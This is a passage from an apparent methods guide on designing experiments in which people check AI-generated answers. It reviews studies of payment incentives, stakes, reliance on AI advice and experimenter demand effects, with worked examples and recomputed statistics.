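Both teams' results support keeping the detailed figures off the decision screen and telling participants that honesty gives them the best chance of winning. *PJ's Elicitation Toolbox*, Healy's page of practical advice, suggests explaining the price list in the instructions or an optional pop-up and having people type a number. For beliefs about a quantity, such as how many of the 40 answers were wrong, it recommends a fixed prize for a guess that is correct or close enough.

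Experimenters can also test their payment rule in a pilot. An overseer who knows that the computer drew an answer from a pool in which 20% are wrong, but who has not yet seen the answer, should report a 20% chance that it is wrong. If many people report 30% or 40%, the payment rule or the screen is distorting their reports.

### How large the stakes should be

The checking condition gives the smallest reward that makes a check worthwhile. Paying far more than that may achieve little. In *Cognitive Biases* (2023), the Nairobi study mentioned earlier, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues offered 1,236 students either $1.30 or $130 for a correct answer to problems known to produce errors of reasoning. The larger bonus brought a significant improvement only on two trick questions with a tempting wrong answer. Even with the $130 bonus, error rates ranged from 40% to 90% across the tasks. A group of 68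 researchers and students of experimental economics had predicted that the larger bonus would improve performance by an average of 25%.

One of the problems was to estimate how likely a woman is to have breast cancer after a positive scan, when 1% of women have it and the scan is positive for 80% of those who do and 9.6% of those who don't. The answer is about 7.8%, but most people guess far too high. Overseers face a very similar decision. If 1% of AI answers are wrong and a tool flags 80% of the wrong ones and 9.6% of the right ones, a flagged answer also has about a 7.8% chance of being wrong. An overseer who misunderstands this will reject too many flagged answers, and a larger bonus probably won't help.

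However, the students had nothing to look up. An overseer who spends another minute on an answer may find a document that settles the question, so higher pay could improve her score more than it improved the students' scores. But Gneezy describes research by Ariely and colleagues in which very large bonuses sometimes lowered performance on tasks involving memory, creativity and motor skill. A sensible starting point for the pilot is to pay somewhat more than the checking condition requires.

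Some researchers question whether the money has to be real. Several recent studies found no significant difference between average results with real and hypothetical stakes. Fitzgerald (2024), in *Identifying the Impact of Hypothetical Stakes on Experimental Outcomes and Treatment Effects*, points out that equal averages do not show that an intervention will have the same effect under both. For example, a display that highlights doubtful claims could have a different effect with hypothetical stakes than with real ones, even if average results were the same.

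| Stakes | Detection rate without the display | Detection rate with it | Average | Effect of the display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical | 55% | 65% | 60% | 10 points |
| Real | 50% | 70% | 60% | 20 points |

The averages are the same, but an experiment with hypothetical stakes would find only half the display's effect. To rule out such a difference, the experimenter has to vary both the stakes and the display. If detection rates have a standard deviation of 20 points, detecting a 10-point effect of the display takes about 130 people, and detecting a 10-point difference between its effects under real and hypothetical stakes takes about 500. In most cases, using real payments from the start would be cheaper than running the larger experiment.

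Fitzgerald's reanalysis of three experiments gives some support to this concern. In one, people divided €5 between themselves and a stranger. Hypothetical stakes raised the average share given away by 9 percentage points. They also made the effect of describing the choice as giving rather than taking about 10 points smaller, though this estimate is imprecise. In the other two experiments, hypothetical stakes changed the average result but did not clearly change the effect of the intervention. The evidence that the problem is common is therefore weaker than the logical argument for the concern.

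Hypothetical stakes may still be useful for studying decisions whose consequences a laboratory cannot reproduce. Gneezy reports that in a classic test of how people choose between gambles, choices with large hypothetical sums predicted choices with large real sums better than choices with small real sums did. But he also cites Holt and Laury, who found that people became more cautious as real payoffs grew but hardly changed as hypothetical payoffs grew. An oversight experiment could ask people to imagine that a missed error would harm a patient, but it should also pay them for accuracy. If the budget is tight, Fitzgerald suggests paying out with a known probability. For example, one participant in ten could receive ten times the usual bonus.

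### When the truth is unknown or arrives late

All of these rules require knowing whether the AI was right. Sometimes that takes time, as when code fails only after weeks of use. In such cases, the experimenter can pay the fixed fee immediately and the bonus on a stated date. Participants may value a delayed bonus less or doubt that it will come, so the experimenter should run a pilot to check whether they work as hard for it as for an immediate one.

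If experts can establish the truth but charge a lot for it, the experimenter can save money by paying each overseer for one randomly chosen record of an agent's work and having an expert verify only that record. Suppose 100 overseers each review 40 different records, and an expert needs half an hour to verify one. Verifying all 4,000 would take 2,000 hours, but verifying one per overseer would take 50. The overseers have the same reason to be careful, because any record might be the one that counts. But at an error rate of 25%, the 100 verified records will contain only about 25 errors, too few to estimate the detection rate precisely.

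If most answers cannot be verified, the experimenter can mix in some whose correctness is known and pay only for those. With 10 such answers among the 40, each reward has to be four times as large to keep the same incentive, since any given answer has only a one-in-four chance of counting. Overseers should know how the payment works but must not be able to tell which answers count. If the known answers are shorter or contain clumsier errors, overseers will learn to concentrate on them. Even when overseers cannot tell the answers apart, the score measures only how well they catch the kinds of errors that somebody already knows how to verify.

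When nobody can verify an answer, it is reasonable to ask people how confident they are in it without paying them based on what they report. Paying them for matching the majority would give them a reason to hide their disagreement, and most students in Healy and Kagel's study reported honestly even when honesty lowered their chance of winning.

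## What paying overseers has changed in experiments

Researchers who study how people work with AI often pay for accuracy, but they seldom test whether the payment changes anything. Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2026), in *Incentive-Tuning*, reviewed 97 papers, published up to November 2023, in which crowd workers made decisions with an AI's help. Of the 88 that described the pay, 47 combined a base payment with a bonus, 36 gave only a base payment and 5 gave only a bonus. (The review puts the base-only papers at 41, but its other totals imply that this figure includes the five that paid only a bonus.)

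Most of the papers gave no reason for the amounts paid. The bonus rules varied widely. Some paid for each right answer, others paid a fixed sum for scoring above a threshold, and a few deducted money for mistakes. Only 12 papers considered how the pay might have affected the results, and only 5 discussed how the researchers had explained it to participants. When two of these studies disagree about how much people trust AI, the difference could come from the pay, and readers can't tell whether it does.

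### When accepting the AI's answer is rational

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, argue that people can rely too much on an AI without being careless or misinformed. In their model, a person either accepts the AI's answer or solves the problem herself. As in the checking condition, γ is the reward for a right answer, β the penalty for a wrong one and λ the cost of effort, here the effort of solving the problem. If the AI's answer has a probability P_AI of being right, accepting it earns her on average

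P_AI·γ − (1 − P_AI)·β

If her own answer would be right with probability P_H, solving the problem earns her

P_H·γ − (1 − P_H)·β − λ

Accepting is at least as good as solving when

P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/(γ + β)

The last term is how much less accurate than her the AI can be before she should solve the problem herself. Suppose she would be right 80% of the time, would give up 2 cents to avoid the effort of solving, and earns 10 cents per right answer with no penalty for wrong ones. The last term is then 0.2, so she should accept any answer that is at least 60% likely to be right. That includes answers from the AI in the running example, which is right 75% of the time, even though she would make fewer mistakes without it. At 50 cents per right answer, the last term shrinks to 0.04 and the threshold rises to 76%, so she should solve the problem herself.

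Holstein and colleagues propose a bonus, θ, for solving a problem independently and getting it right. The condition becomes

P_AI ≥ P_H + (θ·P_H − λ)/(γ + β)

The bonus exactly offsets the effort when θ = λ/P_H, which is 2.5 cents in this example.

Whether to offset it depends on how much a right answer is worth to the employer. If it is worth only 10 cents, as it is to the reviewer, solving the problem gains half a cent on average and takes 2 cents' worth of effort, so accepting the AI's answer is best for everyone. Accepting it becomes a problem when mistakes cost the employer much more than they cost the reviewer. The model also leaves out the most common way of overseeing AI, which is to read its answer and look for a fault.

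### Paying people to work without the AI

Holstein and colleagues tested their bonus on 180 people, who had five minutes to sort up to 30 distorted photographs into 16 categories. With each photograph, participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence. They could accept the answer or sort the photograph themselves on a screen that listed the categories but no longer showed the AI's answer. The AI was right on about half of the photographs. It usually did better than people on 10 of them, worse on another 10 and about equally well on the rest.

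Sixty people earned 6 pence per right answer, however they reached it. Another 60 earned 3 pence per right answer, plus 3 pence if they had solved the photograph themselves. The remaining 60 earned 3 pence per right answer, plus 6 pence for each photograph they solved correctly among the 15 on which the AI's confidence was below 50%. Everyone received a fixed £1 and could earn at most £1.80 more.

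| | No bonus | Bonus on every photograph | Bonus where the AI was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |
| AI answers accepted without solving | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Solved, with the same answer as the AI | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |

Both bonuses made people much less willing to accept the AI's answers, but the exact percentages are doubtful because of how Holstein and colleagues weighted participants. Each person's weight was the number of photographs they completed divided by r(1 − r), where r is the share of AI answers they accepted. People who accepted almost nothing or almost everything therefore count the most, which pulls the averages towards the extremes. In the group with a bonus on every photograph, the overall acceptance rate of 13.0% is lower than the rate for each of the three kinds of photograph (15.4%,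 17.7% and 29.7%), which can't happen with an ordinary average. Averaging the three kinds equally gives acceptance rates of about 48% with no bonus, 21% with a bonus on every photograph and 33% with the other bonus. These are still large drops for groups of this size.

Holstein and colleagues report that the bonus where the AI was unsure raised accuracy by one percentage point, but their statistics for this gain are inconsistent. They give a t of 5.04, meaning that the difference was about five times its standard error, and a d of 0.087, meaning that it was 8.7% of the standard deviation between people. With 60 people per group, a d of 0.087 gives a t of about 0.087 × √(60/2), or 0.5, which chance alone would easily produce.

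A t of 5.04 would require about 6,700 people per group. Someone who completes 25 photographs and gets 64% right has a weight of 25 ÷ (0.64 × 0.36), or about 109. Sixty such people have a total weight of about 6,500, so the test seems to have used the total weight as the number of participants. Reliably detecting an effect this small would take about 2,000 people per group. The gain from 49.9% to 57.3% on photographs where people usually did better than the AI is more interesting, but it has the same problem. Its d of 0.25 gives a t of about 1.4, which is suggestive at best.

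The accuracy figures also leave out the photographs that people didn't reach, and the group with the highest accuracy completed the fewest. If the AI's answers, half of which were right, had been used for the unreached photographs, all three groups would have ended with about 18.6 right answers out of 30.

Holstein and colleagues interpret the last row of the table as evidence of gaming, in which people chose to solve a photograph, copied the AI's answer and collected the bonus. Some participants wrote that they did this. But the measure also counts photographs on which people reached the AI's answer on their own, and these matches become more common when people solve more photographs. The 45.4% figure is therefore an upper limit on copying.

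The bonus on every photograph was also more generous than intended. Holstein and colleagues set it so that always solving and always accepting would earn the same if solving took 20 seconds, but participants in that group needed only about 11. At their speed and accuracy, solving everything earned about £1.02, while accepting everything earned about 45 pence. Most people would give up the AI's help for more than twice the money, so the experiment is weak evidence of how they would respond to a bonus that only made up for the effort. An experimenter who wants to pay for independent judgement should time the task in a pilot and collect each person's own answer before showing the AI's.

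### Paying more for right answers

A simpler approach is to raise the reward for right answers, however people reach them. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) tested this with 114 people who solved difficult mazes while an AI suggested the exit. Each person earned 1 cent per correct maze in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. People accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers when a correct maze earned 50 cents.

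Half of the participants also saw the AI's proposed path drawn on the maze, which reduced overreliance more than the 50-fold rise in pay did. The estimated reductions were 2.47 for the drawing and 0.93 for the pay, on the statistical model's scale. In a separate small experiment, the drawing changed color after the path crossed a wall, and the 15 people who saw this version accepted no wrong answers.

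This is the clearest evidence that pay makes people check an AI's work. Mazes are unusually favorable to this effect, because anyone who traces the path will see whether it goes through a wall. The measure covers only cases where the AI was wrong, so it can't show whether paid people also rejected more right answers.

Pay had less effect in fact-checking, where a careful person can still reach the wrong conclusion. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind had people research AI-written sentences online and judge whether they were accurate. Some participants also saw evidence found by an AI assistant, either alone or with the assistant's reasoning and verdicts. In some groups, people could double their pay by judging at least 80% of the sentences correctly.

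The bonus made people slower but not significantly more accurate. On the 280 sentences the assistant was least confident about, people working alone were right 67.3% of the time without the bonus and 68.9% with it. People who saw the evidence were right 73.3% of the time without the bonus and 72.4% with it. With the bonus, people who saw the assistant's verdicts still did worse than people working alone when the verdicts were wrong.

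One result did favor the bonus. On the sentences that the assistant got wrong, people working alone improved from 61.4% to 67.1%. They never saw the assistant's answers, so they were coping better with difficult sentences, not resisting bad advice. The result was only just significant (p = 0.049), in a study with many comparisons.

The threshold may have weakened the incentive, because someone who is right 70% of the time has only about an 11% chance of reaching 80% on a set of 36 sentences. Jain and colleagues also ran the assisted groups without a bonus first and those with one a week later, so the groups could have differed in something other than the money.

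Larger experiments have tested pay with an AI that was nearly always wrong. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of a team's uniform. In three experiments with 2,508 people, some participants could use an AI and some had money at stake. Those with money at stake gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for saying they didn't know. The table gives the results for people with the AI, first without and then with money at stake. The last column shows how often people with money at stake but no AI said they didn't know.

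| How the AI's answer appeared | Requests to the AI, out of 6 | Right answers | "I don't know" | "I don't know" without the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On request | 5.4, then 4.9 | 10%, then 17% | 1%, then 2% | 21% |
| On request, with reminders of the stakes | 5.3, then 4.5 | 11%, then 16% | 2%, then 8% | 41% |
| Automatically, with reminders of the stakes | Always shown | 7%, then 14% | 1%, then 7% | 39% |

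With money at stake, people asked the AI less often and gave more right answers. Because the AI was almost always wrong, using it less was likely to help, even if people were no better at recognizing its mistakes. If the AI had been right 75% of the time, using it less could have lowered their accuracy.

The money also left most of the problem unsolved. Participants with both the AI and money at stake lost about 6 cents per question on average, which they could have avoided by saying "I don't know" every time. But they had no reason to expect a loss. In the only one of the three experiments that measured confidence, theirs averaged 73.5 out of 100. If they had been right 73.5% of the time, answering would have earned them 4.7 cents per question. Higher stakes can even be a reason to follow an AI for someone who wrongly believes it is reliable.

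### A bonus that nobody earned

Recchia and colleagues also tested a bonus in their experiment where people questioned a language model. The 192 participants gave an answer, chatted with the model and then answered again. Their accuracy rose from 55% before the chat to 71% after it, slightly below the 75% for the model alone, which had originally answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly.

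Half the participants also read the model's arguments for both possible answers before chatting. Their final answers were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others, which is not a significant difference. But they moved less towards the model's original answer, and they were more accurate when that answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues had not planned this last comparison, so it needs to be confirmed in a new experiment.

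The researchers also read the 72 conversations in which a participant reached the right answer although the model's original answer was wrong. In 20 of them, the model switched to the right answer during the chat. In another 40, participants noticed contradictions in the model's replies or pieced together useful information from them. The total therefore overstates how often people detected an error. An experimenter can avoid this problem by showing everyone a fixed AI answer.

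The bonus was £6, about a third of the £18.16 that participants earned anyway. All of them could win it, but only half knew about it. Recchia and colleagues gave a model one of each participant's conversations, told it to imitate that participant's way of questioning, and tested it on 72 similar questions. The participant won the bonus if this raised the model's accuracy by at least 10 percentage points, regardless of their own answers. Nobody did, although one person came close, with a rise from 75% to 84.9%.

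Knowing about the bonus had no significant effect on accuracy or on how far people followed the model. This is very weak evidence about paying for accuracy, because a right answer brought participants no closer to the £6, and they could not know which style of questioning a model would imitate successfully. They were also already spending about seven minutes on each question, so they may have had little more effort to give. The experiment was also fairly small, with 80% power only for a difference of about 9 percentage points, even if each person's four answers count as independent.

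A second study by Recchia and colleagues paid some participants for accuracy, but did not choose them at random. Participants saw an AI's answer to each of 48 questions, then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. An early group of 67 people earned $17.50 per question, and a later group of 39 earned the same plus $15 for each right answer on up to 45 questions. Among people who saw only the AI's answer, both groups were right 74% of the time. Among those who also received AI-written research guidelines, accuracy was 72% in the early group and 75% in the later one. The AI itself was right 75% of the time. Recchia and colleagues also changed the instructions between the groups, so the comparison is rough, but bonuses of up to $675 did not make people more accurate than the AI.

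### Clear instructions and accountability

Money can't make up for unclear instructions. In *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2024) asked 307 people to label 100 photographs of building entrances as barrier-free for wheelchair users or not. One group got a general standard, that a wheelchair user must be able to enter without help. A second got precise rules, which covered doorstep height and required ramps to have a handrail, and a third got an incomplete version of those rules. Half of the people in each group could earn £3 on top of £4.50 if at least 8 of 10 randomly chosen labels were correct.

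People with the general standard were right 74.9% of the time, those with incomplete rules 76.8% and those with precise rules 85.6%. The bonus raised accuracy only from 78.2% to 80.1%, although people who could earn it spent 27% longer on each photograph. Among the three groups, the bonus had a significant effect only on people with the precise rules, probably because extra care helps most when people know what to look for.

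The comparison overstates how much the rules helped, because Laux and colleagues also used them to decide which labels were correct. Someone with only the general standard could reasonably accept a ramp without a handrail and be marked wrong. The general standard lowered accuracy most on photographs with barriers, the equivalent of wrong AI answers. People labeled 60% of these correctly with the general standard and 76% with the rules. An oversight experiment can easily have the same problem. If people are told only to reject "bad" answers, some of their misses will be disagreements about what "bad" means, and a larger bonus won't resolve those.

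Most reviewers at work have a different motive for taking care, which is that a manager may ask them to explain a decision. To test this motive, an experiment would have to pay everyone the same and tell only some participants that they will have to justify their decisions, which none of the experiments above did. In Recchia and colleagues' second study, participants recorded their screens while they worked, and everyone in the later group also had to write down their reasons, so the effect of this requirement cannot be separated from that of the bonus. Holstein and colleagues cite related work by Shaw and colleagues, in which paid workers judged more accurately when the researchers also asked them to consider how their peers would respond. This put mild social pressure on the workers, but none of them had to answer for a mistake.

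Experimenters could tell half of the participants in an oversight experiment that an expert will later discuss three of their 40 decisions with them, without saying which three. They should track the false alarm rate as well as the detection rate, because participants who expect to be blamed mainly for missed errors may protect themselves by rejecting more answers.

### What the evidence on pay supports

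In several experiments, pay changed how people worked with an AI. Depending on the experiment, they took longer, asked for its answers less often or accepted fewer of them. There is much less evidence that pay makes people better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The best evidence comes from mazes, where people can check conclusively whether an answer is right, and from labeling photographs, where the gain was two percentage points. In fact-checking, the task most like ordinary oversight, people paid for accuracy worked more slowly with no clear benefit.

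These studies don't show that experimenters can stop paying overseers. Most compared only two levels of pay, and several rewarded something other than each right decision. None measured how detection and false alarm rates change as the reward for checking ordinary AI answers rises from zero to a generous amount.

A trial at Clemson University will fill part of this gap. Chupak, Loeb and Makowsky (2026) registered it in August as *Human Reliance on AI Recommendations Under Time Constraints and Varying Financial Incentives*. They planned for 400 people to count objects in images under a fixed time limit, with and without an AI that is right two-thirds of the time. Everyone earns 25 cents per right answer, but the penalty for a wrong one is 12.5, 25 or 37.5 cents, depending on the group. Data collection was due to end on 7 October 2026, and the registry lists no results.

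Holstein and colleagues' model predicts that people will accept the AI's answers less readily as the penalty grows. If the effort of counting is equivalent to losing 5 cents, participants do better to accept the AI's answer at the lowest penalty unless the AI is more than 13 percentage points less accurate than they are. At the highest penalty, that threshold falls to 8 points. The trial records separately whether people look at the AI's answer and whether they use it, to distinguish those who consult the AI from those who copy it.

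Participants also state the most they would pay to have the AI for a final set of images. The computer then draws a price, and they buy access at that price if it is no higher than the amount they stated. Their stated amount affects whether they buy but not what they pay, so they do best to state what the AI is worth to them. Chupak and colleagues expect the stated amount to rise with the penalty.

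With about 133 people per group, as registered, the trial can reliably detect a difference between two penalties only if the AI's effect on accuracy changes by an estimated 5 percentage points or more. It could miss smaller differences. In the photograph experiment, the bonus changed accuracy by only one point.

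## Keeping participants from acting out what the experimenter expects

Participants respond to money, but also to what they think the experimenter wants. Researchers call changes in behavior to suit such guesses demand effects. The classic account is Orne's *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment* (1962). Orne was looking for a task so pointless that people would refuse to do it. Each participant got about 2,000 sheets of random digits to add up in pairs, with 224 additions per sheet. The experimenter took away their watches, promised to return eventually, and gave up after five and a half hours. Other participants carried on for hours even though they had a card with instructions to tear up every sheet they finished. Afterwards, they explained the work as an endurance test or something similar.

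Each group had only three or four people, but Orne's explanation has lasted. He thought participants want to be "good subjects", which includes helping the study succeed. An overseer may likewise check all 40 answers carefully for reasons that have little to do with earning 10 cents per decision.

*Experimenter demand effects in economic experiments* (Zizzo, 2009) defines these effects as changes in behavior due to cues about what is appropriate. They can be social, as when people want to please the experimenter, or purely cognitive, as when people are trying to work out what an unfamiliar task requires. Zizzo argues that they are usually a problem only when they push the results in the direction the experimenter predicted.

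### Why oversight experiments are vulnerable

An experimenter who asks people to check an AI's answers has already told them that some are probably wrong. If a new warning or display appears, they can also guess that somebody designed it to help them. Orne noted that the procedure itself can reveal the experiment's purpose. If people take a test, receive some treatment and take the test again, they know that the experimenter expects a change. An overseer who reviews 20 answers, sees highlighting appear and reviews 20 more will draw the same conclusion.

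De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, split the effect that an experimenter observes into three parts:

observed effect = true effect + demand effect with the change − demand effect without it

Suppose overseers who didn't care about pleasing anyone would catch 45% of errors without a warning and 50% with one. The request to check raises both rates by 5 points, and the warning adds another 4 to the second because people guess that it should help. The experimenter then records 50% and 59%. The effect of the request cancels out in the difference between the two rates, but the warning seems to add 9 points instead of 5. Random assignment doesn't solve this, because the warning itself creates the extra demand effect. For an employer who wants to know the detection rate itself, even the 50% is 5 points too high.

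### Instructions that define the job

The experimenter can tell participants what counts as an error, how common errors are, and how payment works without revealing the desired result.

| Part of the study | Wording that defines the job | Wording that reveals the hoped-for result |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment notice | "Judge 40 answers to factual questions." | "Can people catch AI's mistakes?" |
| Task | "Accept the answers you think are right and reject the ones you think are wrong." | "See how many errors you can find." |
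| Error rate | "The computer draws each answer from a pool in which 25% are wrong." | "AI is often wrong, so stay alert." |
| Display | "Highlighting marks the claims the AI was least sure of." | "Our new highlighting helps people find errors." |

Economists have traditionally used abstract instructions that mention no real setting, but Gneezy argues that a meaningful context often helps people understand a complicated task. In an oversight experiment, participants should know that an AI wrote the answers, because their trust in AI is part of what the experimenter is studying. Neutral instructions would neither praise nor criticize the AI.

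The effect of a warning such as "AI can make mistakes" is harder to separate from the hint it gives about what the experimenter wants, because people who read it at work would also infer that somebody wants them to be careful. De Quidt and colleagues note that this kind of pressure can belong to the situation under study when the experimenter stands in for an employer. The experimenter then wants to keep the pressure that real users feel and remove only the wish to please researchers. Showing the control group an equally prominent notice about something else, such as how to open the sources, may help because both groups then see that the researchers have added a message.

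### Measuring demand effects by creating them

Experimenters can't observe how people would behave if they had no wish to please. De Quidt and colleagues therefore create a demand effect on purpose, in both directions, and use the results as limits. In their model, a participant chooses an action *a* to maximize

v(a) + φ·b·a

Here v(a) is what the action is worth to her apart from any wish to please the experimenter, and φ is how much she wants to please. b is her belief about what the experimenter wants, from −1 (she is sure the experimenter wants less of the action) to 1 (she is sure the experimenter wants more). If φ or b is zero, she takes her "natural" action, which is what the experimenter wants to measure.

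The method takes four steps.

1. Write two opposite messages. The weak version tells participants that the researchers expect people who see these instructions to do more, or less, than they normally would. The strong version says "You will do us a favor" by doing more, or less.
2. Assign people at random to one of the messages, within both the control group and the treated group.
3. Measure the average result in each of the four resulting groups.
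4. For the lowest plausible effect, subtract the control group's result under the positive message from the treated group's result under the negative one. For the highest, subtract the control group's result under the negative message from the treated group's result under the positive one.

Suppose an experimenter is testing a new display, and the messages concern how many errors people will catch.

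| Group | Detection rate, negative message | Detection rate, positive message |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 50% | 56% |
| New display | 60% | 67% |

The effect is plausibly between 4 points (60 − 56) and 17 points (67 − 50). People with the new display would still score higher even if they were trying not to help and people with the old display were trying to help.

The limits hold only under two assumptions. One is that the messages don't backfire, so that people told to do more don't do less. De Quidt and colleagues tested this by having 999 people do a task twice, the second time with a strong message. About 65% moved in the requested direction, 30% didn't change and only 5% did the opposite.

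The other assumption is that the natural action lies between the two results. This requires the explicit message to be at least as informative as the cues already in the design. Suppose a participant takes the new display as a hint that the researchers want more errors caught, and thinks there is a 30% chance that the hint reflects their real aim. If she thinks the explicit message has a 50% chance of reflecting it, her belief b is −0.24 after the negative message and 0.70 after the positive one. Her natural action lies between the two results because these values are on opposite sides of zero. If she gives the message only a 20% chance, b is still 0.11 after the negative message, so even the lower result is inflated.

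Nobody can check this second assumption directly. The weak message is probably enough for a small change in layout, but participants may learn as much about the researchers' wishes from a bold warning as from the weak message, so the strong message is safer for a warning.

Estimating the limits also takes more participants than an ordinary comparison. If detection rates have a standard deviation of 20 points, distinguishing a lower limit of 4 points from zero takes about 400 people in each of the four groups, or 1,600 in all. An ordinary comparison needs only 64 per group to detect a 10-point effect. De Quidt and colleagues got similar results more cheaply by having participants repeat a task, with a message, at the end of the session. In an oversight experiment, the repeated task would need new AI answers of equal difficulty, because people would remember the ones they had already checked.

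A less demanding option is to give both groups the same message. The display then adds 10 points when both get the negative message and 11 when both get the positive one. This removes bias from the groups' different beliefs if the message makes participants certain what the researchers want.

### How large demand effects are

De Quidt and colleagues tested their messages on 11 standard tasks with about 19,000 people online. In one task, people divided $1 between themselves and a stranger. They gave away 38 cents on average when the weak message said the researchers expected generosity, and 32 cents when it said the opposite. With the strong messages, they gave 43 and 25 cents. Across all the tasks, the gap between opposite messages averaged 0.13 standard deviations with the weak messages and 0.6 with the strong ones. If detection rates had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, those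 gaps would be about 3 and 12 points.

They also repeated the key-pressing experiment by DellaVigna and Pope. Paying 1 cent per 100 points instead of nothing raised output by 541 points. The estimated bounds on the true effect were 530 and 588 points using the weak messages, and 177 and 949 using the strong ones. Even at the lowest bound, pay increased effort.

In *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024) tested whether a dishonest experimenter could use strong messages to overturn well-known results. People usually overvalue small chances and undervalue large ones. When 236 students stated what they would pay for a chance at $10, asking them to state less for small chances and more for large ones made no real difference. They still offered $1.74 for a 10% chance, which is worth $1 on average, and $6.11 for a 90% chance, which is worth $9.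 The messages didn't eliminate or reverse any expected difference in the laboratory or online, but in the larger online samples they produced a difference where there should have been none. An experimenter who wants to show that a warning does not raise the false alarm rate should therefore be especially careful about demand effects.

In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, Mummolo and Peterson (2018) repeated five published experiments on political topics, such as whether people prefer news from outlets that favor their party, with more than 12,000 people and told some of them the hypothesis. Knowing the hypothesis did not make people more likely to confirm it. When the researchers also offered 25 cents for answers that supported the hypothesis, two effects grew among workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, by 14 and 5 percentage points. The offer changed nothing in samples from the survey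 company Qualtrics. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* likewise reports that learning the hypothesis changed what people believed about the study but not how they behaved.

In *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) review this research and conclude that the threat is limited. They think good design is normally enough, and recommend the bounding method where doubts remain. The three reviewers helped write some of the main studies in this literature, so their review isn't independent, but the separate work on political surveys supports the same conclusion. In an earlier review, *Experimenter Demand Effects*, Vesterlund (2018) knew of no case in which a demand effect had been shown to change a study's qualitative conclusion.

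Inattention may explain part of this. Many of Mummolo and Peterson's participants couldn't pick out the hypothesis from a list minutes after reading it. The blog post *Hey participants in survey experiments arent paying attention* (2019) raises this objection, citing research by Sood on careless online respondents. Overseers who earn money for accuracy have more reason to read the instructions, so they may notice more cues. A World Bank blog post adds that the participants in de Quidt and colleagues' experiments played for trivial sums and never met the researchers. An employee tested by her own company has much more reason to please the experimenters.

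### Whether this evidence covers vigilance

None of these experiments asked people to find hidden errors. Someone who wants to please a researcher can give a stranger more money, but an overseer can't catch more errors just by deciding to. She can look harder, or she can reject more answers and catch some errors by luck.

False alarms help tell these apart, as in the comparison of overseers A and B. If a positive message raises A's detection rate from 60% to 70% and her false alarm rate from 10% to 16%, her sensitivity (d′) stays at about 1.5. If her detection rate rises by the same amount but her false alarm rate stays at 10%, her d′ rises to 1.8. An experimenter should therefore apply the bounding method to both rates.

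A rise in d′ still doesn't show why she looked harder. She might have wanted to please the researchers, or the message might have reminded her to look at details she would otherwise have skipped. It might also have convinced her that errors were common, which would make checking more sensible even if she cared only about money. De Quidt and colleagues assume that a message changes only what people believe about the researchers' wishes, and they acknowledge that the limits can fail if it also changes the natural action.

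That could easily happen in oversight. An overseer who reads that the researchers expect people to catch fewer errors than usual may conclude that the errors are well hidden, and so read more closely. The negative message would then raise her detection rate, and the lower limit would be too high.

Telling every group the true error rate reduces the risk that participants treat the positive message as information about how common errors are. The experimenter can also add a group that sees only a reminder to read each answer to the end. If the reminder raises detection as much as the positive message does, attention alone could explain the increase. This test isn't conclusive, because a reminder also suggests what the researchers want. The reassuring results about donations and political opinions are at best indirect evidence about vigilance.

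### Safeguards

The simplest protection is to show each person only one version of the display, so that nobody can guess the purpose by comparing versions, as Gill and Prowse's players might have done with their prizes. Some researchers think this worry is exaggerated. *Repeated measure designs in survey experiments* describes a 2021 study by Clifford, Sheagley and Piston that recommended showing people several versions whenever possible, but notes that the recommendation rested on six experiments with fairly professional survey takers. In oversight experiments, a display that appears halfway through is such an obvious cue to the purpose that separate groups are usually worth the extra participants.

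When pay depends on results, participants lose money if they sacrifice accuracy to please the experimenter. Suppose each correct decision earns 10 cents and the AI is wrong 25% of the time. An overseer who rejects an unread answer to look vigilant then earns 5 cents less, on average, than one who accepts it. In the key-pressing task, the gap in scores between participants given opposite strong messages was about 600 points when points earned nothing, but only about 170 when 100 points earned a cent. However, in three other tasks, de Quidt and colleagues found that people responded to the messages about equally whether the money was real or hypothetical. Paying by results also can't discourage participants from checking carefully just to please the experimenter, because careful checking earns money too.

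Researchers can also disguise the study's purpose, which Zizzo recommends doing without false statements. For example, an experimenter could vary the font, the order of the sources and the highlighting all at once, so that the highlighting doesn't stand out. Orne thought people would always form some theory about a study's purpose, but that if the purpose was unclear, their theories would differ and have no consistent effect. He suspected that cues influence people most when they convey the purpose without being obvious, since people who become fully aware of it may try too hard to be honest. A thin disguise could therefore be worse than none. Given Mummolo and Peterson's results, an elaborate disguise is rarely worth the trouble.

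Asking people afterwards what they thought the study was about is easy, but the answers are unreliable. Orne described a "pact of ignorance" in which participants know that guessing the purpose may spoil their data, and experimenters don't want to lose the data either. An open question is better than asking people to confirm that they had no idea, and it should come before any list of possible purposes. Without any hint, 33% of Mummolo and Peterson's participants picked the right hypothesis from a list of six or seven.

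Dropping people who correctly guessed the experiment's purpose can bias the results. If only one group sees a warning, more people in that group will guess the purpose and be dropped, so the remaining groups will no longer be comparable. Mummolo and Peterson avoided this by sorting people by whether they had guessed the purpose of an earlier experiment. The effect in the next experiment was 6 points larger among those who had guessed correctly without help, but the standard error was 4 points, so chance could explain the difference. An experimenter can also show the instructions to people who won't take part and ask them what the researchers hope to find.

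Experimenters should publish their exact instructions, screens and recruitment notices. *Low Hopes, High Expectations*, by Klein, Doyen and colleagues, found that method sections usually give little or no information about what might have shaped participants' expectations. Without that information, other researchers can't judge whether a demand effect is likely.

### Planting errors without lying

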